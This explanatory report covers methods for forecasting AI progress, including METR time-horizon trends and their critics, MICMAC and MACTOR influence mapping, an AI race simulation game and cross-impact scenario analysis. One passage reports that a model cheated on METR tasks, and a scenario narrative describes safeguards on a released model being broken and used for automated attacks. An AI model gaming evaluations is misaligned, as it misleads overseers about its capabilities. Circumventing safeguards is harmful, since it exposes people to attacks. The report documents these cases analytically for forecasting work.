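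The comparison is rough because METR used longer and more open-ended tasks for the November measurement. A doubling time of four months was also not the obvious choice in 2025. The original paper reported faster growth in 2024 and early 2025, but with low confidence because only seven frontier models fell in that period. By August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. With a doubling time of 135 days, the forecast for 40 hours would have been early 2027.

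### How a series goes wrong

A wide uncertainty interval is the first sign that a benchmark is saturating. Cotra reports that when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was so high because METR had few tasks hard enough to limit it. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

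With so few long tasks, the estimate also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. When METR (2026) checked the method in March, it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The real model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by sloping gently, which moves its halfway point towards longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent horizon of recent models by up to 35 percent, and some doubled the 80 percent horizon. A forecaster can check for this sensitivity by refitting the data with two or three different curves.

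If test questions have leaked into the training data, which is called contamination, a model should score higher on public questions than on private ones. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changed most models' 50 percent horizons by only 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from just under 12 hours to about 7. Contamination could explain this drop, but so could skill at optimisation. Almost all of the difference came from the public research-engineering tasks, where the model has to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation elsewhere too. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR concluded that the result probably shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, which seems reasonable.

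Developers can also optimise a model for a test without training on its questions. Scores then rise fastest on tasks where developers can reward success automatically. Epoch AI notes that laboratories targeted programming and mathematics, the fields where it found that progress had accelerated.

Models also sometimes exploit the scoring. In June 2026 METR could not determine a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert lists the results as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if attempts that involved cheating are excluded, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. Using the highest figure would show a sharp break in the trend, but METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

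Compute series are easier to measure but depend on inputs that can't grow at the same rate forever. If training compute doubles every 5.3 months, it grows about 2,600-fold in five years. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $260 billion at constant prices, or about $45 billion if the price of computation halved every two years. Electricity raises a similar problem, and the supply of human-written text is limited. These limits can show in company budgets and delayed power connections before growth in the compute series slows, so it helps to calculate the cost that an extrapolation implies for its final year.

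A benchmark trend indirectly has the same weakness, because the time horizon grew while compute was growing nearly fivefold a year. The original METR paper says that slower compute growth could slow the trend and that automating AI research could speed it up.

### Critics of the METR trend

The human times are an obvious thing to question, since the whole scale depends on them. METR's March check found that four-fifths of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four-fifths of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR roughly calculated that correcting for this noise would lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reruns the analysis with the uncertainty included. A systematic error as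 large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

*BRIDGE* (2026) objects that extending the method to a new benchmark requires new human timings or strong assumptions. It instead estimates each task's difficulty from how AI models perform on it, then converts that difficulty into the time a human would need. This would make it easier to include more tasks, although the conversion still depends on some human timings.

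Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

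Fithian's result implies that even if AI improves steadily, its horizon will rise quickly through the easy stretch and appear to accelerate, which could be mistaken for a break in the trend. This might explain some of the faster growth before 2025, but it can't explain much of the growth since then, because a rise from one hour to 40 hours lies beyond the easy stretch.

Other critics accept the numbers but doubt that they describe real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share the chart on social media to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its page on the measurements explains that the tasks are self-contained and well specified, that they mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the timings resemble those of a new hire or freelancer with no background in the project. It also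 reports that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The November 2026 update added tasks that require judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The most serious challenge comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index, then compared them with data OpenAI and Google had published on how the same models perform in the companies' own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier at the start of September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure, implying that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

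Part of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR tested agents on a small set of its own software tasks and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If a company measures tasks by its experienced staff's time, a 5- to 18-fold gap would appear even if METR's measurements were perfect. For a 33-fold gap, this leaves a factor of roughly two to seven to be explained by messier work and errors in converting the index scores.

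Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict, which a difference in people's experience can't easily explain. METR's 2025 paper found similar growth on messier and tidier tasks, but only within its own suite. The internal series covers just four months at one company, but it is closer to what an employer needs to know. Once it is long enough, it would probably be better to extrapolate than METR's for forecasting the automation of office work.

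### What a fitted line can do about breaks

If growth speeds up from a doubling every seven months to one every four, the horizon will be about 25 percent above the old trend after three months, 56 percent above it after six, and 2.4 times the old trend after a year. METR's interval for a single model has often been a factor of two in either direction, and the gap takes more than nine months to reach that size. A forecaster can detect the change somewhat sooner by comparing models on the same tasks, because they share much of the measurement error. But several models still have to appear before the new slope can be distinguished from ordinary scatter.

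METR's series roughly followed this course. In the 2025 paper, o3 was already further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain. Greenblatt estimated in August that progress that year had been perhaps 50 percent faster than before. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on its larger task suite and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, so the trend line did reflect the faster growth, but well after it began.

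A clear departure from a trend can fit more than one kind of break. For the index METR used at Anthropic, dprkay drew a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This matched the data quite well, but so does METR's account, in which the slope nearly doubles with no jump. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, the two versions differ by about eight points after two years, or half a year's progress at the old rate. METR's analysis does count against a jump with no change in slope.

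Outsiders with only the published index scores could have measured the faster growth, but they would have needed other evidence to tell whether it came from AI's contribution to research, larger models or a change in training. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

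Extending the trend further requires a judgment about whether whatever sped it up will last. In its original paper, METR asked when the horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, that takes 2.1 more doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it will reach 167 hours at about the end of June 2027. If growth returns to seven months per doubling, the date is early 2028.

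## How to map variables and actors by their influence

Whether AI progress keeps its recent pace depends on what drives it and what affects those drivers. Godet's MICMAC, developed in a study of the future of nuclear energy in France, helps experts trace these influences. They score how strongly each variable directly affects each of the others, and repeated matrix multiplication then reveals which variables act mainly through others. Godet's later MACTOR uses similar tables for actors such as companies and governments.

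### Filling in the influence matrix

In *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, Arcade, Godet and colleagues advise a group to begin by using interviews and brainstorming to list every variable that might matter, up to about 80. The group then writes a glossary that defines each variable, describes its past and expected trend, and notes any break in that trend that people assume, hope for or fear. Writing the glossary is the only step in MICMAC that directly addresses discontinuities, so the later calculations are unlikely to reveal a break that nobody in the group has thought of.

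The definitions also affect the scores. One expert might take "regulation" to mean how strict the rules are, and another how quickly governments write them.

Next, the group draws up a table with every variable in both the rows and the columns. For each pair, it scores the row variable's direct effect on the column variable as 0 (none), 1 (weak), 2 (medium) or 3 (strong). In a typical finished table, about 80 percent of the cells are 0. Seventy variables require 4,830 judgments, which take a group of up to 12 people two or three days. The whole exercise can last three to six months.

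Arcade and colleagues warn against scoring an indirect influence as a direct one. If investment improves AI mainly by paying for chips, and chip supply is on the list, the group should score investment's effect on chips and the chips' effect on capability, but not a direct effect of investment on capability. They also warn against scoring an influence between two variables that rise together only because a third drives both. The manual discourages scoring influence in both directions between the same two variables, except as a last resort. A map of AI needs that exception because capability and AI research influence each other, and leaving out either link would omit the feedback loop that matters most.

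### A worked example

Here is an invented table with five variables. "Automated research" means the share of AI research that AI systems carry out.

| Effect of row on column | Investment | Capability | Automated research | Regulation | Adoption | Influence (row sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | – | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Capability | 2 | – | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Automated research | 0 | 3 | – | 0 | 0 | 3 |
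| Regulation | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 3 | 4 |
| Adoption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Dependence (column sum) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 22 |

A row sum measures how much a variable directly affects the others, and a column sum measures how much the others directly affect it. Capability has the most influence by a wide margin, with a row sum of 9. Automated research has only 3, less than regulation, because capability is the only variable it affects directly.

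Squaring the matrix counts two-step paths. Automated research affects capability (3) and capability affects regulation (1), so the path from automated research to regulation has a weight of 3 × 1 = 3. Cubing it does the same for three-step paths, seven of which start from automated research. The heaviest goes to capability, back to automated research and to capability again, with a weight of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The other six add 54, for a row sum of 81.

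| Variable | Direct | Squared | Cubed | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 9 | 27 | 175 | 633 |
| Investment | 4 | 30 | 108 | 606 |
| Automated research | 3 | 27 | 81 | 525 |
| Regulation | 4 | 10 | 54 | 228 |
| Adoption | 2 | 8 | 40 | 162 |

Automated research now ranks above regulation in influence because it affects the most influential variable in the table, while regulation mostly affects adoption, which has little effect on anything else.

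Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues (2014), in *A new fuzzy linguistic approach to qualitative cross impact analysis*, have the analyst stop multiplying the matrix when one more multiplication leaves the rankings for both influence and dependence unchanged. Here the fourth power gives the same rankings as the third, so the cubed matrix is the result. According to Arcade and colleagues, rankings usually settle at paths of four or five steps, and the MICMAC software never goes beyond the ninth power.

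Indirect influence can change the order much more in a full-size study. Arcade and colleagues report a 65-variable study of an African country. When the analysts counted indirect influence, the nature and quality of state intervention rose from 8th place to 2nd, and the influence of the Western model of development rose from 25th to 12th. The quality of economic infrastructure fell from 15th to 31st.

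### Reading the chart

MICMAC plots the variables on a chart, with dependence on the horizontal axis and influence on the vertical axis. Lines at the average dependence and average influence divide the chart into four zones. In the cubed matrix, both averages are 91.6.

| Variable | Influence | Dependence | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 108 | 84 | Determinant (high influence, low dependence) |
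| Capability | 175 | 126 | Relay (high on both) |
| Automated research | 81 | 92 | Result (low influence, high dependence) |
| Adoption | 40 | 108 | Result |
| Regulation | 54 | 48 | Autonomous (low on both) |

Determinant variables drive the system, and result variables mostly respond to it. Someone looking for possible breaks would start with the relay variables, because a change in one of them spreads to the others and can come back to amplify or dampen the original change. Arcade and colleagues call some of these variables potential fracture points. They also judge the system's stability from how the points are spread across the chart. If most points lie near the axes, in an L, the system responds fairly predictably to changes in its determinant variables. If they lie along the diagonal, with influence and dependence rising together, the system is unstable.

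In the cubed matrix, automated research is in the result zone by a margin of 0.4. It moves to the relay zone at the fourth power, returns to the result zone at the fifth, and is in the relay zone again from the sixth to the ninth. Its rank stays the same throughout. An analyst who stopped at the cubed matrix, as the rule requires, would therefore describe automated research as a consequence of other changes, but one who continued to the ninth power would call it a possible source of a break.

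### What can change the ranking

Suppose one expert persuades the group that automated research has only a weak effect on capability, perhaps because a chip shortage limits the number of experiments, and the group lowers that score from 3 to 1. The row sum of automated research in the cubed matrix drops from 81 to 21, the lowest of the five. The heaviest path includes this score twice, so the path's weight falls from 27 to 3. With a score of 2, automated research still comes third once the ranking settles. Its rank, third or last, therefore depends on one score about which informed people could easily disagree. *Sensitivity analysis in the scenario method* (2011) proposes a way to measure how much errors in the experts' scores affect MICMAC's results. For a small table, an analyst can simply change each score by one point and recalculate.

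The mathematics also has gaps. Settanni, Heijungs and Srai (2022), in *Where have all the equations gone?*, point out that MICMAC's developers assumed without proof that the ranking would settle. If a table has no feedback loops, there is no ranking to settle on, because its higher powers contain only zeros. This happens at the fourth power if investment affects chips, chips affect capability, capability affects adoption and there are no other links.

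Settanni and colleagues also find it unclear whether the method multiplies the scores themselves or first replaces every score above zero with a 1. In the example, this choice reverses the main result. With ones, the row sums of the cubed matrix are 17 for capability, 11 for investment, 9 each for regulation and adoption, and 7 for automated research, which comes last. Multiplying the scores assumes that a strong influence is exactly three times a weak one, but experts were only asked to put influences in order.

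DEMATEL, a related technique from the 1970s, has sounder arithmetic. It divides every score by the largest row sum to get a matrix A, then adds up the paths of every length:

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. The division makes longer paths count for less, so the sum stays finite. On the invented table, DEMATEL gives the same order as MICMAC. It also puts automated research last when the disputed score falls from 3 to 1, so its better mathematics doesn't make up for the uncertainty in that score. *EXIT* offers another way to calculate indirect influence from experts' scores.

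Leaving out a variable can matter as much as misjudging one. Suppose the group adds chip supply and scores its effect on capability at 3 and on automated research at 2. It scores investment's effect on chip supply at 3 and regulation's, through export controls, at 2. With all the old scores unchanged, regulation's cubed-matrix sum rises from 54 to 150, while that of automated research rises only from 81 to 105. Regulation is again ahead of automated research because the table now includes one of the main ways governments can affect AI. The group could not have detected this omission from the five-variable table alone.

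Villacorta and colleagues point out that MICMAC gives the same ranking for a system in which every influence is very weak as for one with the same links in which every influence is very strong. In the example, doubling every score multiplies each row sum of the cubed matrix by eight but leaves the order unchanged. This is a problem especially for anticipating sudden change, because the strength of the loop between capability and automated research decides whether AI progress accelerates. Growth can sustain itself if a gain in capability produces enough extra research for another gain of at least the same size, but the effect dies away if each gain is smaller than the last.

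The scores also don't show whether an influence is positive or negative. Capability increases adoption directly, with a score of 3. It also leads to regulation (1), which affects adoption (3), so this second path has a weight of 3 too. The second path counteracts the first if regulation restricts adoption, but reinforces it if clear rules make buyers more confident. The table is the same in either case, and MICMAC counts both paths towards capability's influence.

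The scores also leave out time. A software improvement discovered by an AI system might reach the next model within weeks, while new investment may take years to become a working data centre, yet each is a single step in the matrix. A path of three steps could take two months or ten years, so a forecaster can't get the lead time of a break from a MICMAC ranking. Balouli (2026), in *MICMAC in Prospective and Foresight Studies*, mentions a variant called MICMAC-T that adds delays. Villacorta and colleagues address the vagueness of the scores instead. Their experts choose words such as "strong", which the method treats as a range from 2 to 4 centred on 3, and the results are also expressed in words.

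### The case for doing it anyway

Arcade and colleagues accept that the scores are subjective and that a group can agree on something false. They consider the discussion the main benefit. Going through every pair makes people from different fields define their terms and consider links they would otherwise have skipped. They estimate that about 80 percent of the results confirm what the group already believed, and that the other 20 percent surprise it and deserve a closer look.

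They take the 80 percent as partial validation of the method, but this is a weak argument. The experts supplied the scores, so the results should agree with their opinions whether or not those opinions are right. The surprises are more useful if the group checks them against outside evidence.

They defend the rough scale by arguing that the pattern of links matters more than the exact strength of each one. This is probably truer of a table with 70 variables, where one score is among thousands, than of a table with five. They leave out signs and delays, arguing that the information is hard to get, that models containing it become unmanageable beyond about 20 variables, and that such models are poor at showing how the network of influences itself might change. A map of AI with only five or ten variables is well below that size limit, so it could reasonably include signs and delays.

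The example supports the defenders in one respect, because it shows that the group should spend its time on how much automated research improves capability, the score that determines the ranking. Evidence such as METR's assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic can help answer that question. The matrix is useful for finding a group's most important disagreement, even if nobody trusts the final ranking.

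Published studies often end with the ranking. Balouli counted 921 English-language journal articles on MICMAC from 2016 to 2025, and annual output rose from 26 to 197 over that period. Of these articles, 8.5 percent used MICMAC alone, and more than half combined it with interpretive structural modelling (ISM), which arranges variables in a hierarchy. Settanni and colleagues note that ISM papers often use the name MICMAC for just the influence-dependence chart, so many of the 921 may not use Godet's multiplication. They also find that recent work tends to follow a template and resemble survey research, with little of the structured group discussion that the founders of these techniques intended.

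### Actors and their goals

MACTOR uses two tables to describe the people and organisations whose decisions change variables such as investment and regulation. The first shows how much each actor can influence each other actor, scored from 0 to 4. The second shows each actor's position on each goal, scored from −4 (strong opposition) to +4 (strong support). Arcade and colleagues recommend including 10 to 20 actors, and suggest asking each one about the others, since few will reveal their own strategy.

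These invented scores cover four groups involved in AI:

| Influence of row on column | Laboratories | Governments | Chip makers | Investors | Direct total | Total with indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | – | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Governments | 3 | – | 3 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| Chip makers | 3 | 1 | – | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Investors | 4 | 0 | 1 | – | 5 | 12 |

MACTOR calculates indirect influence through one other actor, scoring each route by the weaker of its two links. In this table, investors have no direct influence on governments, but they influence laboratories (4), which influence governments (2), so this route adds 2. The method assumes that indirect pressure can be no stronger than the weaker link, which is arguably more natural than MICMAC's multiplication. When indirect influence is included, investors move ahead of laboratories.

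The second table might look like this:

| Actor | Release models faster | Require safety tests before release | Relax limits on chip exports | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | +3 | −1 | −1 | 0.69 |
| Governments | +1 | +3 | −3 | 1.59 |
| Chip makers | +2 | 0 | +4 | 0.48 |
| Investors | +3 | −2 | +2 | 1.24 |

The power column is calculated from the first table. An actor's power is its share of all influence multiplied by the ratio of its influence to the sum of its influence and dependence, scaled so that the average across actors is 1. Actors therefore have more power when they influence others more and depend on them less. The unweighted positions on chip exports add up to +2, in favour of relaxing the limits. When each actor's position is multiplied by its power, the total falls to about −1, because governments are the most powerful actor and oppose relaxing the limits.

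Counting agreements also suggests possible alliances. Laboratories and governments agree on two goals but disagree on safety tests. Chip makers and investors have no conflicts. Arcade and colleagues warn that an actor can't expect another's support on one issue while opposing that actor on another, so each must decide which goals to put first.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst groups the actors. The American and Chinese governments want opposite things from export controls, and combining them in one row hides the conflict most likely to matter. Laboratories also differ from one another. But each extra actor adds another row and column of scores to justify, which is why Arcade and colleagues treat 20 actors as a practical limit.

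Godet's team illustrated MACTOR with air transport around Paris. They scored six actors, using material from a 1978 study that looked ahead to 1990. Local residents' associations ranked second in total influence because they could put pressure on the state, and charter airlines ranked last. In December 1989, an aviation magazine described Europe's charter companies as close to collapse. The airlines' low ranking fits that description, but the team developed MACTOR only after 1985 and redrew the main table from memory, so they could have known how events were turning out when they chose the scores.

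As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a MACTOR study of worldwide AI development, though companies or governments may have made one. Arcade and colleagues write that recent analyses of actors' moves are almost always confidential, because an actor that reveals which questions it is asking also reveals part of its strategy.

In MACTOR's final step, the group writes hypotheses about how the balance of power might change, including sudden changes, and uses them in the scenarios. MACTOR itself doesn't predict when an alliance will break. Its tables show who has a motive and the means to act, but not how the others would respond.

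### Playing out an AI race

Role-play puts people in the actors' positions and lets them respond to one another. In his survey *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) judged participatory methods such as workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising, provided they are realistic and use real data. He also helped create *Intelligence Rising*, a game about an AI race.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of the game between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. A session usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played governments, normally the United States and China, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

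Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and can keep some secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for budget, soft power, military power and cyber power. Research advances through a series of technologies towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, another dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

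Races developed in almost every game where companies made their research public. American companies often deceived their own government, while the Chinese government and the Chinese company tended to act together. Governments generally responded to the problems of the last generation of AI and seldom prepared for the next. A global stability score could fall from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Disputes over computing power became common, and in around a third of the most recent games they were the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan.

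The sharpest reversals came late in the game. Teams often stole model weights (the files that contain a trained AI system) or the secrets behind a system's design. A theft on the last turn could wipe out a lead built over the whole game. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Only a few games included an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, usually at least one chose to cheat.

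In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy transformative AI the option to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players took those concerns seriously outside the game. Pausing before anyone had built such a system often led to a better ending.

Neither MICMAC nor a capability trend is likely to reveal these breaks. If one country steals another's best model, the balance of power changes overnight without changing any benchmark series. The games also show the steps leading to the break. The follower finds out how far ahead the leader is, fears permanent domination and attacks before the leader can deploy. The games don't provide a date or a probability. Forty-three sessions under nearly the same rules can't show how often real AI races would end this way.

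The rules account for some of the findings. The designers deliberately let companies get ahead unless governments acted early, so the governments' slowness is partly a result of the game's design. The rules may also explain the refusal to delay, since a team that waits on the last turn may gain nothing, while a real company could deploy its system a year later.

The evidence also depends heavily on three facilitators, who helped to design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied on memory and on reports for some clients, so most findings are described with words like "often" instead of counts. Many sessions took place in Britain, and the players were mainly young, educated Europeans and North Americans. The facilitators observed that teams playing China tended to take safety more seriously than those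 playing American companies. This is weak evidence of what China's government would do, because it comes from how Western players imagine China.

The game's designers made technology advance faster than their own median forecasts, partly to unsettle the players, and by 2024 they found the accelerated timetable surprisingly close to reality. The game was less accurate about actors. It treated start-ups as outside shocks, but they went on to produce many of the leading systems.

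Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to build and run their own games. Sessions with Chinese players, or with rules that reward patience, would show whether players refused to delay because of this game's design or because of something more general about AI races.

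## How to turn an influence map into scenarios

To turn a MICMAC ranking of variables into scenarios, an analyst still has to work out which states of those variables could occur together. Morphological analysis does this by listing every combination of states and discarding the incompatible ones. Cross-impact balance goes beyond compatibility by scoring how much each state favours or hinders the others, then keeping the combinations whose states support one another.

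### Listing the combinations

In morphological analysis, the analyst chooses a short list of factors and a few possible states for each. Multiplying the numbers of states gives the number of combinations. Three factors with two states each give 8 combinations, nine such factors give 512, and 15 factors with three states each give more than 14 million.

Nobody can judge that many combinations individually, so the analyst takes the factors two at a time and asks whether their states could coexist. With nine two-state factors, ruling out a single pair of states removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. This makes the method fast, but it also means one bad judgment can remove a quarter of the possible futures. Excluding a pair is safe if the two states logically contradict each other, but if the reason is that one state would probably prevent the other, the exclusion relies on a causal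 claim that may be wrong.

A yes-or-no test also does not account for the strength of an influence. A scenario can pass with three mild tensions but fail because of one strong tension, even if other influences would have outweighed that tension.

### The rule of cross-impact balance

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced cross-impact balance in 2006. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes it as a way to identify possible stable futures, with scores that can come from published research, consultations with experts or the analyst's own estimates. MICMAC's table has one unsigned score for each pair of variables. Cross-impact balance instead scores the effect of each state of a variable on the states of other variables, often from −3 to +3, with a negative score when one state hinders another.

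To test a scenario, the analyst takes one factor at a time and adds up the scores that each of its states receives from the other factors:

score of a state = sum of the influences on it from the chosen states of all other factors

A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the chosen state scores at least as high as each alternative. Ties are allowed.

Here is an invented example with three factors. Compute can be ample or tight, regulation light or strict, and capability growth fast or slow. The table gives the scores for influences on each factor's first state, and the second state always gets the opposite score.

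| Influence of row on column | Ample compute | Light regulation | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample compute | – | 0 | +2 |
| Tight compute | – | 0 | −2 |
| Light regulation | +1 | – | +1 |
| Strict regulation | −2 | – | −1 |
| Fast growth | +1 | −1 | – |
| Slow growth | −2 | +1 | – |

The −1 in the regulation column is based on the assumption that fast progress alarms the public and leads governments to tighten the rules. Slow growth lowers the score for ample compute by 2 because disappointed investors stop paying for data centres.

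One scenario combines ample compute, light regulation and fast growth. Ample compute receives +1 from light regulation and +1 from fast growth, for a total of +2, compared with −2 for tight compute. Fast growth also scores higher than its alternative, with +3. But light regulation receives −1 and strict regulation +1, so the scenario fails. The next table shows the same test for all eight combinations. A positive total favours the first state of a factor and a negative total favours the second.

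| Scenario | Compute | Regulation | Growth | Factors that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, light, fast | +2 | −1 | +3 | Regulation |
| Ample, light, slow | −1 | +1 | +3 | Compute, growth |
| Ample, strict, fast | −1 | −1 | +1 | Compute |
| Ample, strict, slow | −4 | +1 | +1 | All three |
| Tight, light, fast | +2 | −1 | −1 | All three |
| Tight, light, slow | −1 | +1 | −1 | None |
| Tight, strict, fast | −1 | −1 | −3 | Growth |
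| Tight, strict, slow | −4 | +1 | −3 | Regulation |

Only tight-light-slow is consistent. The analyst can also start from an inconsistent scenario, move each failing factor to its favoured state, and recalculate. If the analyst starts from ample-light-fast, regulation becomes strict, compute becomes tight, growth slows, and regulation becomes light again. Compute stays tight because growth is now too slow to attract investment.

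### Two stable states

Now suppose that fast growth makes AI companies politically powerful, so that its effect on light regulation is scored +1 instead of −1. Ample-light-fast becomes consistent, and tight-light-slow remains consistent. A score of 0 would give the same result because of the rule on ties.

Cross-impact balance represents a possible discontinuity as two stable states. The world can stay in one until a disturbance pushes it into the other, where it then stays. In the example, whether such a jump is possible depends on how governments respond to fast progress, which a forecaster would not see in a time series of compute.

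The model can also show which disturbances are large enough to move the world from one stable state to another. Suppose the analyst always changes the factor whose current state is furthest behind its best alternative. If a shortage makes compute tight in the fast-growth world, compute recovers before growth slows, and the shortage has no lasting effect. If the shortage persists until growth has slowed, the world stays in the slow state even after the cause of the shortage has gone. A burst of investment that makes compute ample is enough to move the slow world into the fast one.

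These results depend on the updating rule. If the model updates compute and growth at the same time, either disturbance makes it alternate forever between ample-light-slow and tight-light-fast. The model also doesn't predict when the jump will happen, because its steps have no fixed length, as in MICMAC, and the table doesn't show when a shortage will begin.

### From drivers to scenarios in Iran

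Mohebbi and Torfi (2025), in *Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran*, used the structural method from start to finish to produce scenarios for 2035. They asked 12 experts, three academics and nine people from the public or private sector, to rate 25 drivers for importance and uncertainty. Twelve drivers scored high enough on both to go into MICMAC. The researchers then entered the six most influential drivers into ScenarioWizard, a program for cross-impact balance. The six drivers were government support, infrastructure and data, the challenges of a technological "singularity", geopolitics, innovation centres, and the use of AI in priority industries. Five drivers had three states and one had two, which makes 486 combinations.

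The result was four scenarios. In "AI Vacuum", weak policy and isolation bring stagnation. In "AI Renaissance", strong support and foreign partnerships make Iran a regional leader. In "Mirage of AI", growth is uneven and depends on foreign technology. In "AI Transactions", international cooperation brings moderate growth.

Only Vacuum and Renaissance pass the consistency test. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had graded the states from desirable to critical. If experts believe that good policy helps infrastructure and bad policy harms it, the method will tend to find one world where everything goes well and one where everything goes badly. The other two scenarios have negative consistency values, yet the English conclusion recommends that Iran move towards one of them, Transactions. By the experts' scores, that scenario would not be consistent without further changes.

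The MICMAC stage also has a problem. The experts found an influence in 122 of the 132 ordered pairs of the twelve drivers, but according to Godet's manual, about 80 percent of the cells should be zero. The experts probably counted many indirect influences as direct ones, though the drivers may instead be unusually interconnected.

Mohebbi and Torfi call Vacuum the most likely scenario because it has the greatest weight in the software. But in cross-impact balance, a scenario's weight is usually the number of starting combinations that lead to it, not its probability. A scenario that many hypothetical combinations lead to may still be hard to reach from the real starting point.

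The study does name breaks. In Vacuum, Iran's innovation system fails in about 2031, and in Renaissance the country joins an international technology coalition in about 2026. Those years come from the written narratives, because the matrix contains no dates. An observer could check whether Iran had joined a coalition, but the study sets no threshold for states such as "limited and insufficient support", so two observers could disagree about whether they had occurred.

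### Five futures from 512 combinations

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published worldwide scenarios based on morphological analysis. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five main futures: a plateau, dominance by a few companies, international diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid take-off. Each has two possible endings.

According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team first listed 25 factors that could change important decisions. It kept nine that seemed reasonably independent and gave each a yes-or-no definition, which made 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten narratives. Twenty outside experts then helped revise the narratives.

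The team describes four exclusions. For example, it ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought AI would not otherwise become enough of a security priority. This is debatable, since governments could start racing because they expect automated research. Applied strictly, the four exclusions would leave 210 combinations. The team therefore made most of the reduction, from 210 to about ten, by grouping similar cases and judging which mattered most for policy.

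Many of the definitions are specific enough to check. Automated AI research counts as achieved when agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. An international safety agreement must bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China. "Scalable alignment", another important factor, is much harder to observe. It requires a method that reliably gives AI systems their developers' goals even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work, and it's unclear how anyone could confirm this in advance.

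The narratives also include sudden changes with specific dates. In the plateau scenario, the fictional company FrontierAI begins a training run in early 2027 with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares crash and investment largely stops. In the other, it is much more reliable, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. By December 2027, a research collective has broken the rival model's safeguards, and hackers are running automated attacks with uncensored versions that circulate online. The result of a single training run, which outsiders could observe, determines which ending follows. The writers chose the date, and the team deliberately gave no likelihoods.

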